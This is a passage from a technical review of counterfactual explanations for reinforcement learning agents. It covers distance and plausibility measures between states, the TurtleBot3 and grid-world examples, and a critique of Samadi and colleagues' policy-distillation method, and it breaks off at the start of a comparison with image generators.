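In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that the two differ even though the same search finds both. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. He imagines an image classifier that is always right. It would have no adversarial examples, but the search would still find counterfactuals for it, such as a 9 that resembles the original 3.

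Freiesleben also sees a less important difference in how close the altered input has to be to the original. An attacker can use any input that is close enough, whereas a counterfactual that is not the closest one can mislead. If a loan applicant's counterfactual needlessly changes her gender as well as her income, gender will look like a reason for the refusal. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent and derive upper limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

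Freiesleben's imaginary classifier is a good argument that the concepts differ, but his main criterion is hard to apply to a policy because it requires a correct label for the altered input. For a policy, that label would be the correct action, which depends on all the rewards that could follow and is unknown in most environments. The braking example doesn't need a correct action either, since a user learns something from the 20-metre gap whether or not braking there is wise.

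A more practical test is whether the altered input shows a different situation. Adding visual noise to a frame of Space Invaders leaves every ship and bullet where it was, so no change in the game justifies a different action. This test depends on what the inputs mean, which is close to Browne and Swift's position. A developer can still learn from the noise that the policy is fragile, but a player who asks why the agent moved left learns nothing about the game.

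Freiesleben also explains why a search over images so often ends in noise. Training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input with another label is therefore probably unlike anything the network has seen. This separation is weaker for policies, because successive frames are nearly identical and the agent may still act differently in them. Genuine counterfactuals can therefore lie close by, but a search over pixels will still return noise if the noise is closer.

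### Stacked frames and categories

A single image does not show motion, so many policies take the last few frames as input. Samadi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual for such a policy must alter all the frames consistently. On a motorway, for example, the cars' positions across frames must form a manoeuvre that real cars could make at a legal speed.

The problem also arises without images. Suppose the braking agent received the last four gaps, measured 0.2 seconds apart, instead of the closing speed. At 5 metres per second, it would see gaps of 33, 32, 31 and 30 metres. If the search changes only the last gap, to 20 metres, the new input implies that the cars closed 11 metres in 0.2 seconds, or 55 metres per second. If the agent then brakes, the user cannot tell whether the short gap or the implausible speed was responsible. Gaps of 23, 22, 21 and 20 metres would be consistent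 with the original speed. But this changes four features by 10 metres each, so it is four times as large a change by both the distance and the sparsity measure.

DiCE's search gives fractional values to categorical features, such as the colour of a traffic light or the contents of each square in a grid. If a policy was trained only on lights coded 0 or 1, its output for a light coded 0.4 is unreliable, and so is the gradient that guides the search. Trying every combination, as Wachter and colleagues did for race, avoids fractional values, but an 8 by 8 grid whose squares can each hold one of five things has 5⁶⁴ possible states. For states made of separate variables, *STACHE* (2025) uses an exact search instead of gradients to find the smallest changes that alter the action.

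### DiCE on a trained robot policy

Few researchers have applied Wachter's search or DiCE unchanged to a trained policy. DiCE is still used for classifiers, for instance in *Gallstone Classification Using Random Forest Optimized by Sand Cat Swarm Optimization Algorithm*. But EARL, the library by Gajcin and colleagues, includes four methods, and neither DiCE nor Wachter's search is among them. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alters the agent's actions instead of the state.

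Work on communication networks offers similar explanations but uses neither method. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) describes "what-if" explanations for policies that allocate network capacity. An engineer changes the traffic load or the length of a queue and observes how the policy's action responds. This measures sensitivity but does not look for the smallest change that would lead to a chosen action. *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals* (Islam, Barua and colleagues, 2026) explains an agent that controls a wireless network, but derives its counterfactuals from a causal model.

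In the clearest direct application, Remman and Lekkas tried DiCE on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Its policy receives 180 distance readings from a laser scanner, one for every two degrees around the robot, plus the direction and distance of its goal. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, each between −1 and 1. Remman and Lekkas used DiCE's genetic algorithm and had to modify the code to handle two continuous outputs.

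The test scene was simulated, with walls to the left and right and the goal straight ahead. The robot drove forward at 0.96, and DiCE had to find sensor readings that would make it reverse without turning much. A large obstacle in front of the robot would have been a sensible answer, but DiCE returned readings that looked like noise. Changing the weights on proximity and sparsity to bring the result closer to the original scene did not help.

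DiCE did not use gradients in this test, so gradients cannot have caused the noise. Remman and Lekkas suggest that it may come from the number of readings and the correlations between them. Neighbouring readings usually come from the same object, but DiCE can change each one separately. The evidence is limited to a single scene judged by eye, and Remman and Lekkas concede that the comparison may favour their own method. They did not try DiCE's other search options.

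Their own method places up to five circles and rectangles around the robot and calculates what the scanner would read. A genetic algorithm then adjusts the shapes until the policy's output falls in the wanted range. (As printed, the formula for the proximity term has the wrong sign and would reward distance.) This produced a realistic layout in the comparison scene. When they asked what would make the real robot reverse in an empty room, the counterfactuals they show all had an obstacle directly in front of it. They put a cardboard box in a similar place, and the robot began by reversing. They also asked why the robot preferred to pass a box on the left. All 100 counterfactuals that made it turn right had obstacles only on the left.

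A counterfactual for one action may reveal little about what the robot does next. In a further experiment, Remman and Lekkas put a large box in front of the robot, which made it reverse. They then searched for a change that would make it drive forward, hoping that it would crash. The counterfactual they chose added more obstacles in front, which seems counterintuitive. They placed a second, smaller box slightly to the right of the first. The robot drove forward at first, as the counterfactual had indicated, but then edged back and forth, turned right and went around both boxes.

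Wachter's search and DiCE's both cover only a single state, so neither could have predicted that route. Gajcin and Dusparic consider explanations based only on state features most suitable for deterministic tasks with one goal and one objective, where each action depends only on the current state. The robot had one goal and a policy without memory, but a single flipped action still predicted its route poorly.

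## Measuring the distance between two states

The second term of Wachter's loss, d(x, x′), adds up the changes in features. For a loan application, this total roughly indicates how hard the change would be to make. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that most work on classifiers uses it this way, assuming that similar inputs are easy to reach from each other. But an agent can move between states only through actions, so two states with almost the same features may be many actions apart, or no sequence of actions may connect them.

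### A wall in a grid

For example, an agent might move through a grid with five rows and five columns, where a wall separates columns 3 and 4 everywhere except in row 5. The state consists of the agent's row and column, and each action moves the agent one cell up, down, left or right. The goal is in the top right corner, at row 1, column 5. In columns 1 to 3, the policy moves the agent down to row 5 and then right. In columns 4 and 5, it moves the agent right to column 5 and then up.

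The agent is at row 1, column 3, and moves down. A user asks what would have made it move right. Two states compete to be the answer:

| Counterfactual state | Feature distance | Fewest steps | Expected steps if one move in five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 4 | 1 | 9 | 11.25 |
| Row 5, column 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The cell at row 1, column 4 is just across the wall, but to get there the agent has to go down four rows, across one column and back up four rows. If each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, a step takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so the nine steps take 11.25 attempts.

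A search by feature distance returns the cell across the wall, so the user learns that the agent would have moved right on the other side. A search by steps returns the cell at the bottom of column 3, so the user learns that the agent will move right once it reaches row 5. Rescaling the features does not help because, whatever weight the column has, columns 3 and 4 are as far apart as columns 2 and 3, which are a single step apart.

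Feature distance can also be large between states that are close together in time. On a busy road, for example, every car's position changes within a second. In the bike-sharing test by Gajcin and colleagues, three methods that searched through the agent's actions found counterfactual states that differed from the original in 31% to 59% of their features on average.

### Similar states that the agent cannot reach

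Gajcin and Dusparic give an example from chess. For a given position, they used FACE to find a counterfactual position in which the best move would be to move a piece from c4 to c8. FACE returned a position much like the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. The returned position was itself possible, because FACE accepts only real data points. However, FACE's path through the data links positions because they are similar, whether or not a legal move connects them.

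*RACCER* provides figures for the same problem by testing GANterfactual-RL, which trains a neural network to turn a state into a similar one where the policy acts differently. In a small grid game about shooting a dragon, the resulting counterfactuals scored 0.98 for proximity, where 1 means identical features. They also scored 0.98 for reachability, where lower is better and 1 means that a search of up to 20 actions did not find the state. RACCER's own counterfactuals scored 0.99 for proximity and 0.13 for reachability, so the two methods differed greatly in reachability despite nearly equal feature distances. This is partly because GANterfactual-RL often added or removed trees and walls that the agent had no control over. However, the search covered only some of the possible runs, so a score of 1 does not prove that a state is unreachable. RACCER also selects its counterfactuals partly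 by the number of actions needed to reach them, which gives it an advantage on this measure.

Travel distance can depend on direction, whereas feature distance is the same both ways. Suppose the wall in row 1 were a ledge that the agent could drop off but not climb. Getting from column 4 to column 3 would take one step, and getting back would take nine. Some moves in chess, such as captures and pawn moves, cannot be reversed at all.

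Distance is measured from the factual state when the explanation gives advice about the future, and from an earlier state when it accounts for the past. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a farmer who asks an AI system why it predicts a low tomato yield. "Had you planted beans" changes only one feature, but the farmer would have to go back to the start of the season to make that change. "Had you watered more yesterday" goes back only one day, and Gajcin considers it more informative.

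### Candidate measures

Researchers have used or proposed at least six measures of the distance between states:

| Measure | Two states are close if | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled L1 or L2 | Their features have similar values | A scale for each feature | Ignores walls and rules |
| Distance in the policy's latent space | The policy network represents them similarly | Access to the inside of the network | Similar representations may be far apart in travel |
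| Number of actions | A short sequence of actions leads from one to the other | A simulator that can start from any state | Ignores chance, and the cost rises steeply with length |
| Expected hitting time | The agent arrives soon on average | Transition probabilities or many simulated runs | Infinite if the agent might never arrive |
| Learned temporal distance | The agent tends to arrive soon, judging by recorded runs | Many rollouts and a second network | Unreliable for states missing from the rollouts |
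| Bisimulation metric | The same actions bring similar rewards and similar next states | Rewards and transition probabilities | Expensive, hard to explain, and can ignore travel |

L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the features, and L2 is the straight-line distance. Dandl and colleagues divide each feature's change by the range of its values in the data, instead of by the median absolute deviation (MAD) that Wachter uses. The range is zero only if the feature never changes, but a single outlier can widen it. *STACHE* does not scale the changes. It adds up the changes in numerical features and counts 1 for each categorical feature that differs.

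The result also depends on how the developer describes the state. If the grid's state were a single cell number, counted row by row, the agent would start in cell 3 and one step down would take it to cell 8, a distance of 5. If the cell number were treated as a category, every other cell would be at a distance of 1.

**Latent space.** Olson and colleagues measure the straight-line distance between compressed versions of the policy network's internal representations. This distance can discount image details that the policy ignores. But the network learns its representations to choose actions, and that training doesn't make the distance match the number of steps between states.

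**Number of actions.** *RACCER* measures distance as the length of the action sequence that leads to the counterfactual. Finding the shortest sequence is easy in a grid of 25 cells, but Gajcin and Dusparic expect an exact search to require too much computation in environments with many features. The bike-sharing agent has 250 possible actions, so there are more than 15 million sequences of three actions.

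In that task, the methods Gajcin and colleagues tested took between 35 and 191 seconds to find a counterfactual by searching through actions. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond, after many hours of training. Gajcin and colleagues also had to modify the simulator so it could restart from any intermediate state, which is rarely possible with a physical system. A count of actions also has no useful gradient, so it cannot simply replace the distance term in Wachter's search.

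The **expected hitting time** is the average number of steps until the agent first reaches a given state. Because it is an average, it accounts for chance. Gajcin gives the example of a loan applicant who needs more disposable income and plays the lottery to get it. One play might be enough, but the applicant would probably have to play many times.

The expected hitting time is not a useful distance if the agent might never arrive. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of falling into a pit that ends the run on its way round the wall. The expected hitting time is then infinite, although the agent arrives 99 times out of 100.

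### Distances learned from recorded runs

Learned temporal distances can avoid this problem. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define the distance from a state s to a state g as

d(s, g) = min over π of log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)]

where p(g | s) is the probability that an agent that starts in s and follows policy π is in g at a random future time. The factor γ sets how quickly the probability of picking a later time falls. Dividing one probability by the other cancels out whatever happens after the agent first arrives. The distance therefore equals −log of the average of γᵀ under the best policy, where T is the hitting time. A run that never arrives adds zero to the average and does not make the distance infinite.

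If the agent is certain to arrive in a fixed number of steps, the distance is that number times −log γ, so dividing any distance by −log γ converts it into steps. With γ at 0.9, the two cells on either side of the wall are 9 steps apart if every move succeeds and about 11.1 if one move in five fails, which is close to the expected number of steps, 11.25. The 1% risk of falling into the pit adds only 0.1 of a step. The choice of γ determines how heavily the measure penalises risk. A 50% risk would add 6.6 steps with γ at 0.9 and 69 with γ at 0.99.

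This distance is a *quasimetric*. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so going from one state to another through a third is never shorter than going directly, but the distance can differ between the two directions. Myers and colleagues estimate it with contrastive learning, which trains a network on recorded runs to recognise which states tend to follow each other. They then subtract the estimated distance from a state to itself, so that this distance becomes zero. The method needs no model of the environment, and they used it on simulated movement tasks with up to 111 dimensions.

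Developers can also build the asymmetry into the network. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one that represents each state as a list of numbers. One part of the distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists. The other part counts only the amounts by which numbers in the first list exceed those in the second. If the first state has a 5 where the second has a 2, this part can add 3 to the distance from the first to the second and nothing in the other direction.

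Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* that any such distance also depends on the policy the agent follows. In the grid, the shortest route to the cell across the wall takes nine steps, but the distance under the agent's own policy is infinite, because the agent goes up only in column 5 and so never reaches that cell. Methods that learn directly from recorded runs often estimate distances for the policy that produced the runs. Myers and colleagues add constraints to recover the shortest routes from such data, even when outcomes are random.

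Their guarantee holds only if the policy that produced the data covers every state and action, which a trained policy rarely does. If every rollout of the grid policy starts to the left of the wall, none passes through row 1, column 4, and the network has to extrapolate the distance to that cell. Counterfactual states often lie off the agent's usual routes, so this weakness matters more for explanations than for reaching familiar goals.

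Researchers developed these learned distances to help agents reach goals, and no counterfactual generator published since 2025 appears to use one. A learned distance could in principle replace the distance term in Wachter's loss, because it is a neural network and so has a gradient. But the search would pass through inputs unlike any state in the rollouts, where the learned distance may be wrong.

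*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method that generates alternative runs in which every state stays within a set distance of the matching state in a recorded run. It suggests a bisimulation metric for environments where no other distance is available, but warns that such metrics take a lot of computation and that users may not understand why two states count as close. Bisimulation metrics also don't measure how far the agent must travel between two states. If a building has two sealed rooms with the same layout and rewards, matching spots in the two rooms are at distance zero, although the agent can never get from one to the other.

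### Advice and debugging

The case for travel distance applies only when someone wants to reach the counterfactual state. A developer who wants to know which features affect a policy's choice of action may prefer an unreachable state that differs in only one feature. If the action changes, that feature must be responsible. A state several actions away rarely differs in only one feature, because others change along the way.

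*STACHE* measures distance on features alone and deliberately includes states that the agent could not reach from its current one. In one test, a taxi is at the passenger's location and the trained policy picks the passenger up. The destination is fixed for each trip, so the taxi cannot reach the same state with a different destination. Including such states shows that the policy still picks the passenger up when only the destination changes. If the taxi is one cell away, or the passenger is somewhere else, the policy moves the taxi instead. Its decision to pick someone up therefore depends on where the taxi and the passenger are.

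The same method can expose faults in a policy. In an empty room with a goal in one corner, one policy moved forward as expected, but almost any change to the agent's position or direction made it turn instead. This fragility was not apparent from the rewards recorded during training.

Gajcin disagrees that unreachable states are suitable for explanation, and separates explaining a policy from correcting it. Telling a user that a self-driving car would have avoided a crash at a lower speed gives information about the road but does not explain why the agent did not slow down. Even for explanation alone, Gajcin requires that the agent could have reached the counterfactual state from the factual state or an earlier one, and that its own policy could have led there. Other states, such as a chess position without kings, may never occur in the agent's experience, and the policy's actions in them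 can be misleading.

This is a good argument against the position without kings, since a network's output for an input unlike anything in its training may be arbitrary. It is weaker against the taxi example. The taxi cannot change its destination during a trip, but the policy was also trained on trips to other destinations, so a state that is unreachable from the current one can still have appeared in training. For debugging, the state only needs to be one that could occur in some run.

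The user study in *RACCER* offers some support for Gajcin's view that reachable states help people understand an agent. Participants who saw RACCER's counterfactuals predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, against 71% for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's. They also rated RACCER's explanations as more useful for understanding the agent, but did not find them significantly more actionable. If reachability is valuable mainly for giving advice, it should have improved the actionability ratings most. However, the study did not isolate the effect of distance, because the two methods also differ in validity. Only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals in this game led to the target action.

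The right measure depends on what the user wants to know. A user who wants advice needs the expected number of steps from the current state, or a learned estimate if simulation is too slow. A user who wants to know how a past decision could have gone differently needs the steps counted from an earlier state, and one who wants to anticipate what the agent will do needs the number of steps under the agent's own policy. A developer checking which features affect an action should use feature distance and limit the search to states that could occur in some run.

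## Deciding which states are plausible

Methods for classifiers, such as REVISE and FACE, judge plausibility from the training data, and recent work often adds a numerical score. In *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026), three standard outlier detectors score each valid counterfactual. One of them, the local outlier factor, compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) reports that, even for classifiers, very few methods prioritize plausibility.

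Since a policy has no training set, researchers have used four substitutes: states from rollouts, a generative model trained on rollouts, hand-written rules, and a simulator. These substitutes don't all test the same thing, because "plausible" has three meanings that papers often treat as one.

### Three meanings of "plausible"

A state can be possible under the rules of the environment, likely under this particular policy, or realistic in the eyes of a person. A state can pass one of these tests and fail another:

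| State | Possible under the rules | Likely under this policy | Looks real to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heavily sprayed field, when the agent avoids pesticides | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bike station short of five bikes, although the scheme met all demand | No | No | Yes |
| An ordinary Pacman position with a smudged ghost | Yes | Yes | No |

The first row comes from Gajcin's example of a farmer who asks an AI system about a low predicted yield. The answer "Had you used more pesticide" describes a possible field, but it misrepresents the system's behavior because the system would never recommend pesticide. In the last row, the game could reach the position but would never draw it that way.

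Papers are hard to compare because they use terms differently. Olson and colleagues use "fidelity" for how much an image looks as if the game produced it. Gajcin and colleagues use the same word for how likely the policy is to take the path to a state, and they measure "plausibility" by the rules of the environment. In their earlier survey, Gajcin and Dusparic suggest counting a state as realistic if the agent is likely to visit it.

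### Four substitutes for training data

The developer can substitute a set of rollouts for the training set, accepting a counterfactual only if it is one of the recorded states or close to one. Gajcin and Dusparic call this the most straightforward approach, since methods built for classifiers can then treat the recorded states as training data.

Even a very large set of rollouts may not contain a good counterfactual. Olson and colleagues recorded 25 million steps of Space Invaders and looked up the most similar state in which the agent took a different action. The result was always a real frame, but it was not always close to the original. In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in Canniballs, a grid game in which a ball eats weaker opponents. They searched for states that would change the agent's expected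 return, its confidence or the riskiness of its situation. For a third of their queries, no recorded state qualified. Those that did qualify differed from the original in about 1,755 features on average, while states built with a generative model differed in about 5.

Accepting any state close to a recorded one allows more answers, but some of those states are impossible. For example, removing a king from a recorded chess position changes one square, while an ordinary move changes two. The impossible position is therefore closer to the recorded one than the position after a legal move.

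A generative model can score the plausibility of states that are not in the rollouts. Yeh and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and then reconstructs it, on 1,000 recorded episodes from each of three environments. They scored each state by how much its reconstruction differed from the original, expecting the network to reproduce familiar states more accurately. To check the score, they labelled 4,176 generated scenes from a StarCraft II scenario, looking for errors such as half-drawn units or a second copy of a unique building. They tuned a threshold on about half of the scenes, and on the rest the score agreed with their labels 95% of the time. Calling every scene plausible would have been right 66% of the time.

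However, the score measures how closely a state resembles the network's training data, and a state can resemble that data without being real. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, real recorded states had an average anomaly score of 0.11, while states generated by one of the methods averaged 0.07, making them more plausible than the real ones by this measure. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that likelihoods from such models may be too poorly calibrated to detect outliers. A generative model can also combine parts of its training data in impossible ways. In the game Seaquest, Olson and colleagues' network once generated an image with the submarine in two places, although no training image contained two submarines.

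Writing rules by hand requires knowledge of the environment but no data. For the bike-sharing policy, Gajcin and colleagues check that each station holds no more bikes than its capacity, lends no more than its capacity, and has a shortage smaller than its capacity. Such rules catch only the errors that their author thought of. For example, a state can pass all three checks while recording both a shortage of five bikes at one station and that the scheme met all demand. A state in which every station is full also passes, even if the scheme owns too few bikes to fill them. GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals passed 82% of the time, so at most 82% of them were possible.

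A simulator enforces every rule built into it, including those that nobody thought to write down as a check. A search can use the simulator to take actions from a real state and consider only the states that result, as RACCER does. Every state found this way is possible, at least in the simulator. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that features then change together, following the environment's causes and effects.

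The other way is to edit a state first and test it afterwards. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024), a paper about training robots, tests edited recordings from a simulated kitchen this way. The simulator repeats the recorded actions 50 times, and the test measures how likely the edited final state is given the spread of the 50 results. Most of the paper's edits passed. But a simulator that can start from any state may also run from an impossible one, just as a chess program that doesn't check its starting position will move pieces on a board without kings. A replay can therefore confirm that one state leads to another without confirming that the first could occur.

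### What rollouts leave out

Rollouts of a good policy omit many states needed for an explanation. In the grid with the wall, if every move succeeds, each run from row 1, column 3 takes the same route round the wall and visits only 11 of the 25 cells. None of these is in the upper part of column 4, where the policy would also move right. If a user asks what would have made the agent move right, a search of the rollouts will find an answer only in row 5.

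The gap is widest for actions that an agent takes only in trouble. A skilled driving agent brakes early and rarely needs an emergency stop, so its rollouts contain very few states that could explain one.

The usual remedy is to make the agent act at random some of the time. Olson and colleagues do this on 20% of steps. In the grid, a random move left from column 5 takes the agent into column 4, but it reaches row 1, column 4 in only about one run in 300 because that takes two unlikely moves in a row. Random actions also add states that the policy would never reach on its own. At a rate of 20%, the chance of ten steps without a random action is only about 11%, so most recorded states come soon after a random action.

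Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tried to correct for these biases. They point out that consecutive frames are very similar, that trained agents often repeat a few good routes, and that agents take some actions much more often than others. They also used 20% random steps, but kept only the states in which the policy had chosen the action. They deleted duplicates, then discarded states with common actions until the actions were balanced. This reduced 400,000 frames to 277,045 for a Pacman agent rewarded for eating power pills, and left 40,580 for one rewarded only for surviving the ghosts.

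For a third Pacman agent, they also trained their generator on uncleaned data. Only 45% of its counterfactuals then produced the target action, compared with 59% when they trained it on cleaned data. The comparison somewhat favours the cleaned data, because the test states came from the cleaned set.

Cleaning the dataset helps a generator learn about rare actions, but it removes the information about how often the policy visits each state. After duplicates are removed, a state that occurs in every run counts the same as one that occurred only once. A developer who wants to know which states are likely under the policy therefore also needs the original rollouts, recorded without random actions.

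### Actions in unfamiliar states

A policy's action in a state far from any it has visited may also mean little, because the network was trained little on such states. In Q-learning, a common training method that Saulières summarises, each step corrects the Q-value for the state the agent was in and the action it took there. When a neural network estimates the Q-values, all states share the same weights, so the Q-values of an unvisited state change only as a side effect of corrections for other states, never in response to a reward received there.

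The network outputs an action even for an impossible state. The braking policy in the earlier example brakes at a gap of −2 metres, just as it does at 10. Suppose the grid policy is a neural network, and the agent rarely or never visited row 1, column 4 in training. "It would have moved right there" would still be true of the network, but the move might only reflect how the network extrapolates from other cells, and the user would learn little about how the agent normally decides.

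Olson and colleagues support this concern, warning that the target action can have a high probability even in obviously fake images. But researchers do not seem to have measured how quickly a policy's actions become unreliable as states get less familiar.

Rollouts of the finished policy leave out some of the states the network learned from, because the agent acted more randomly early in training and visited states that it now avoids. A developer who kept the training data could also compare counterfactuals with those states, although the network may have forgotten some of what it learned from them.

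Gajcin's requirement that the policy could have led to the counterfactual state offers some protection against untrained outputs, but applied strictly, it also rules out useful questions. For example, someone might ask what would make a careful driving agent stop in an emergency, which involves a state the agent tries to avoid. For such questions, it makes more sense to require that the state is possible and that the agent met similar ones in training.

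### Features that cannot change, or cannot change alone

The rules of the environment fix some features in different ways. In the bike-sharing task, a station's capacity stays the same, and the holiday status can't change until the next day. The weather can change at any time, but the agent can't influence it.

Whether a search should hold such features fixed depends on what the counterfactual is for. A search meant to advise a farmer should hold the weather fixed, because the farmer can't change it. But varying the weather can show how it affects the agent's decisions. Gajcin accepts changes caused by chance as well as those caused by the agent.

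A developer could look for immutable features automatically by checking which ones never change during a rollout. The bias in rollouts affects this check too, because a door that the agent never opens would appear immutable, like a wall.

Other features can only change together, like the successive frames that show how objects move. Huber and colleagues' generator produces one frame, but the agent takes four as input, so they tested each counterfactual by giving the agent four copies of the generated frame. Four identical frames show a game in which nothing moves, which is unusual in Pacman. Some of the changes in action may come from the missing motion rather than the edit.

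### Hidden variables and changed goals

Many agents see only part of the state, which Saulières calls an observation. Huber and colleagues, for example, cropped the score and remaining lives out of the game frames, so the same image can come from a player's first life or last. A counterfactual observation is possible if at least one full state could produce it, but the hidden part of the state affects how likely it is and what would happen next. If a search removes a parked van from a driving agent's camera image, it must also fill in what was behind the van, and the original image does not show whether that was an empty pavement or a child.

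Some policies for partly hidden environments use recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. If the search changes only the current observation, the memory still reflects the original run. The memory might then contain a record of the agent picking up a blue key, while the changed observation shows it holding a green one. To avoid such contradictions, the search would have to change earlier observations too.

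Changing the agent's goal can also produce a combination of goal and state that is missing from the rollouts, even when each is common on its own. Suppose a taxi with a passenger on board turns right at a junction to collect a second passenger, and the explanation is that it would have turned left if it had been delivering the first. The rollouts may contain many visits to that junction and many deliveries, but if the taxi always takes a shorter road when delivering, none of those deliveries passes the junction. Gajcin and Dusparic observe that such a counterfactual is unlikely to occur under the agent's current policy, and leave open where to search for it.

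If the policy takes the goal as an input, a developer could record extra runs in which the goal switches at random moments. These runs would show what the agent does at the junction when it has a delivery to make, but not how likely that situation is in normal use, because the developer controlled when the goal switched.

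## Gradient search on a simplified copy of the policy

A policy that drives from images reacts to other cars, but a search over pixels cannot easily move a whole car. Samadi and colleagues therefore run Wachter's search on a second, smaller network that takes the cars' positions and speeds as input. Their method is the most explicit transfer of Wachter's loss to reinforcement learning. They tested it on highway driving, roundabout driving and the Atari game Pong. The policies were trained with three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns Q-values, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the action probabilities directly. The paper has two versions with different results.

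### From images to objects and back

The method has four steps:

1. Train the policy on images. This network is the *teacher*, and its actions are the ones to explain.
2. Train a *student* network to pick the same actions from a list of objects. Copying a policy into another network is called *policy distillation*.
3. Run Wachter's search on the student, changing the numbers in the object list.
4. Redraw the altered list as images and check whether the teacher also changes its action.

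In the earlier version, the driving teachers receive four stacked frames of 128 by 64 pixels, or 32,768 numbers, and their students receive 24 numbers. In Pong, the student receives 16 numbers, apparently the positions of the two paddles and the two coordinates of the ball in each of four frames. Samadi and colleagues describe the student as three orders of magnitude smaller than the teacher, but the layers they list for driving give the teacher about 1.6 million weights and the student about 73,000, so the teacher has about 22 times as many.

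### Copying the policy

The student learns from pairs, each made up of an object list σᵢ and the teacher's outputs tᵢ for the same moment, with one number per action. If uᵢ stands for the student's outputs, the three losses that Samadi and colleagues compare are:

- squared error: Σᵢ ‖tᵢ − uᵢ‖²
- negative log-likelihood: −Σᵢ log P(the student picks the teacher's best action in σᵢ)
- KL divergence: Σᵢ softmax(tᵢ/τ) · ln[softmax(tᵢ/τ) / softmax(uᵢ)]

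The softmax function turns outputs into probabilities, and the temperature τ controls how even they are. If the teacher's outputs are 2 for keeping speed and 1 for braking, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, about 0.55 and 0.45 at τ = 5, and almost exactly 1 and 0 at τ = 0.1.

The losses differ in how much of the teacher's outputs they preserve. Suppose the outputs in another state are 2 and −5. With the log-likelihood loss, the student has the same target in both states, because keeping speed is the best action in both. With squared error, or KL divergence at a moderate temperature, the student also learns that the first state is much closer to a change of action, which a counterfactual search relies on. But even a good copy is least reliable near the boundary between two actions, where the search ends, because small copying errors can change the chosen action there. An error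 of 0.6 in each output can reverse the choice in the first state but not in the second.

### The search and the validity test

With f for the student and a′ for the target action, the loss is

L(σ′) = λ(f(σ′) − a′)² + d(σ, σ′)

As in Wachter's original method, the search looks for the σ′ that minimises the maximum of this loss over λ. The formula defines f(σ′) as the action itself, which gives no useful gradient when actions are only numbered labels. The program therefore presumably compares the student's action scores or probabilities.

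Samadi and colleagues use the straight-line distance for d, without the scaling by median absolute deviation that Wachter recommends. They want sparse changes, but this distance tends to spread a change over several features, as it did in the braking example.

The last step accepts a counterfactual only if

T(s) ≠ T(s′) = S(σ′)

where T is the teacher's action, S the student's action, and s and s′ are the images drawn from σ and σ′. The teacher must change its action, and the two networks must agree on the new one. An accepted counterfactual is therefore true of the teacher, even though the search ran on the student.

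The test cannot show that the counterfactual is the closest one. Suppose the teacher brakes at any gap below 20 metres, but the student learned a threshold of 22. Starting from 30 metres, the search stops just below 22, where the teacher still keeps its speed, so the test rejects the result. If the student learned a threshold of 18 instead, the search stops just below 18. The teacher brakes there, so the test accepts the result, even though a gap just below 20 would have been closer to the original 30.

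### How well the student stands in for the teacher

The earlier version of the paper reports the average reward of each network over ten trials of 30 episodes, together with the share of valid counterfactuals:

| Task and algorithm | Teacher's score | Student's score | Share of score kept | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, A2C | 300.4 | 273.6 | 91% | 70% |
| Highway, DQN | 436.1 | 378.6 | 87% | 82% |
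| Highway, PPO | 493.2 | 379.9 | 77% | 83% |
| Roundabout, A2C | 176.3 | 123.2 | 70% | 73% |
| Roundabout, DQN | 201.9 | 182.3 | 90% | 76% |
| Roundabout, PPO | 235.5 | 203.4 | 86% | 93% |

The Pong row repeats the roundabout figures exactly. This must be a mistake, since the paper gives 21 as the maximum score in Pong.

Scores are a poor guide to validity, although Samadi and colleagues take similar student and teacher scores as a sign that the distillation has worked. On the highway, the A2C student kept the largest share of its teacher's score and had the lowest validity, while the PPO student kept the smallest share and had the highest validity. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible reason for the mismatch is that an agent's score depends mostly on the situations it meets often, and a counterfactual usually lies in a less common one.

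The later version reports validity of 87% to 97% on the highway, 61% to 87% in the roundabout and 76% to 92% in Pong. Compared with the earlier version, validity is higher on the highway and lower in the roundabout. These figures do not distinguish between failures in which the search never flipped the student's action and failures in which the teacher disagreed with the student.

The result also depends heavily on λ. For the PPO agent on the highway, validity was 97.38% with λ at 0.99 and 22.25% with λ at 0.1. As in the loan example, a low λ keeps the search too close to the original. Samadi and colleagues seem to have kept λ fixed, since raising it during the search, as Wachter's procedure requires, should have made the starting value matter much less. A higher λ may also hide copying errors by pushing the altered state further past the student's boundary, where the teacher's output is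 more likely to match the student's, but it makes the change larger than necessary.

### Comparison with image generators

Samadi and colleagues compare their method with two that generate the altered image with a neural network, one by Olson and colleagues and one by Huber and colleagues. A year later they published a generator of their own. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, use a saliency map to steer the generator towards the pixels that matter most to the policy. It was tested against the same two rivals, with the same figures for them. Each range covers the three algorithms:

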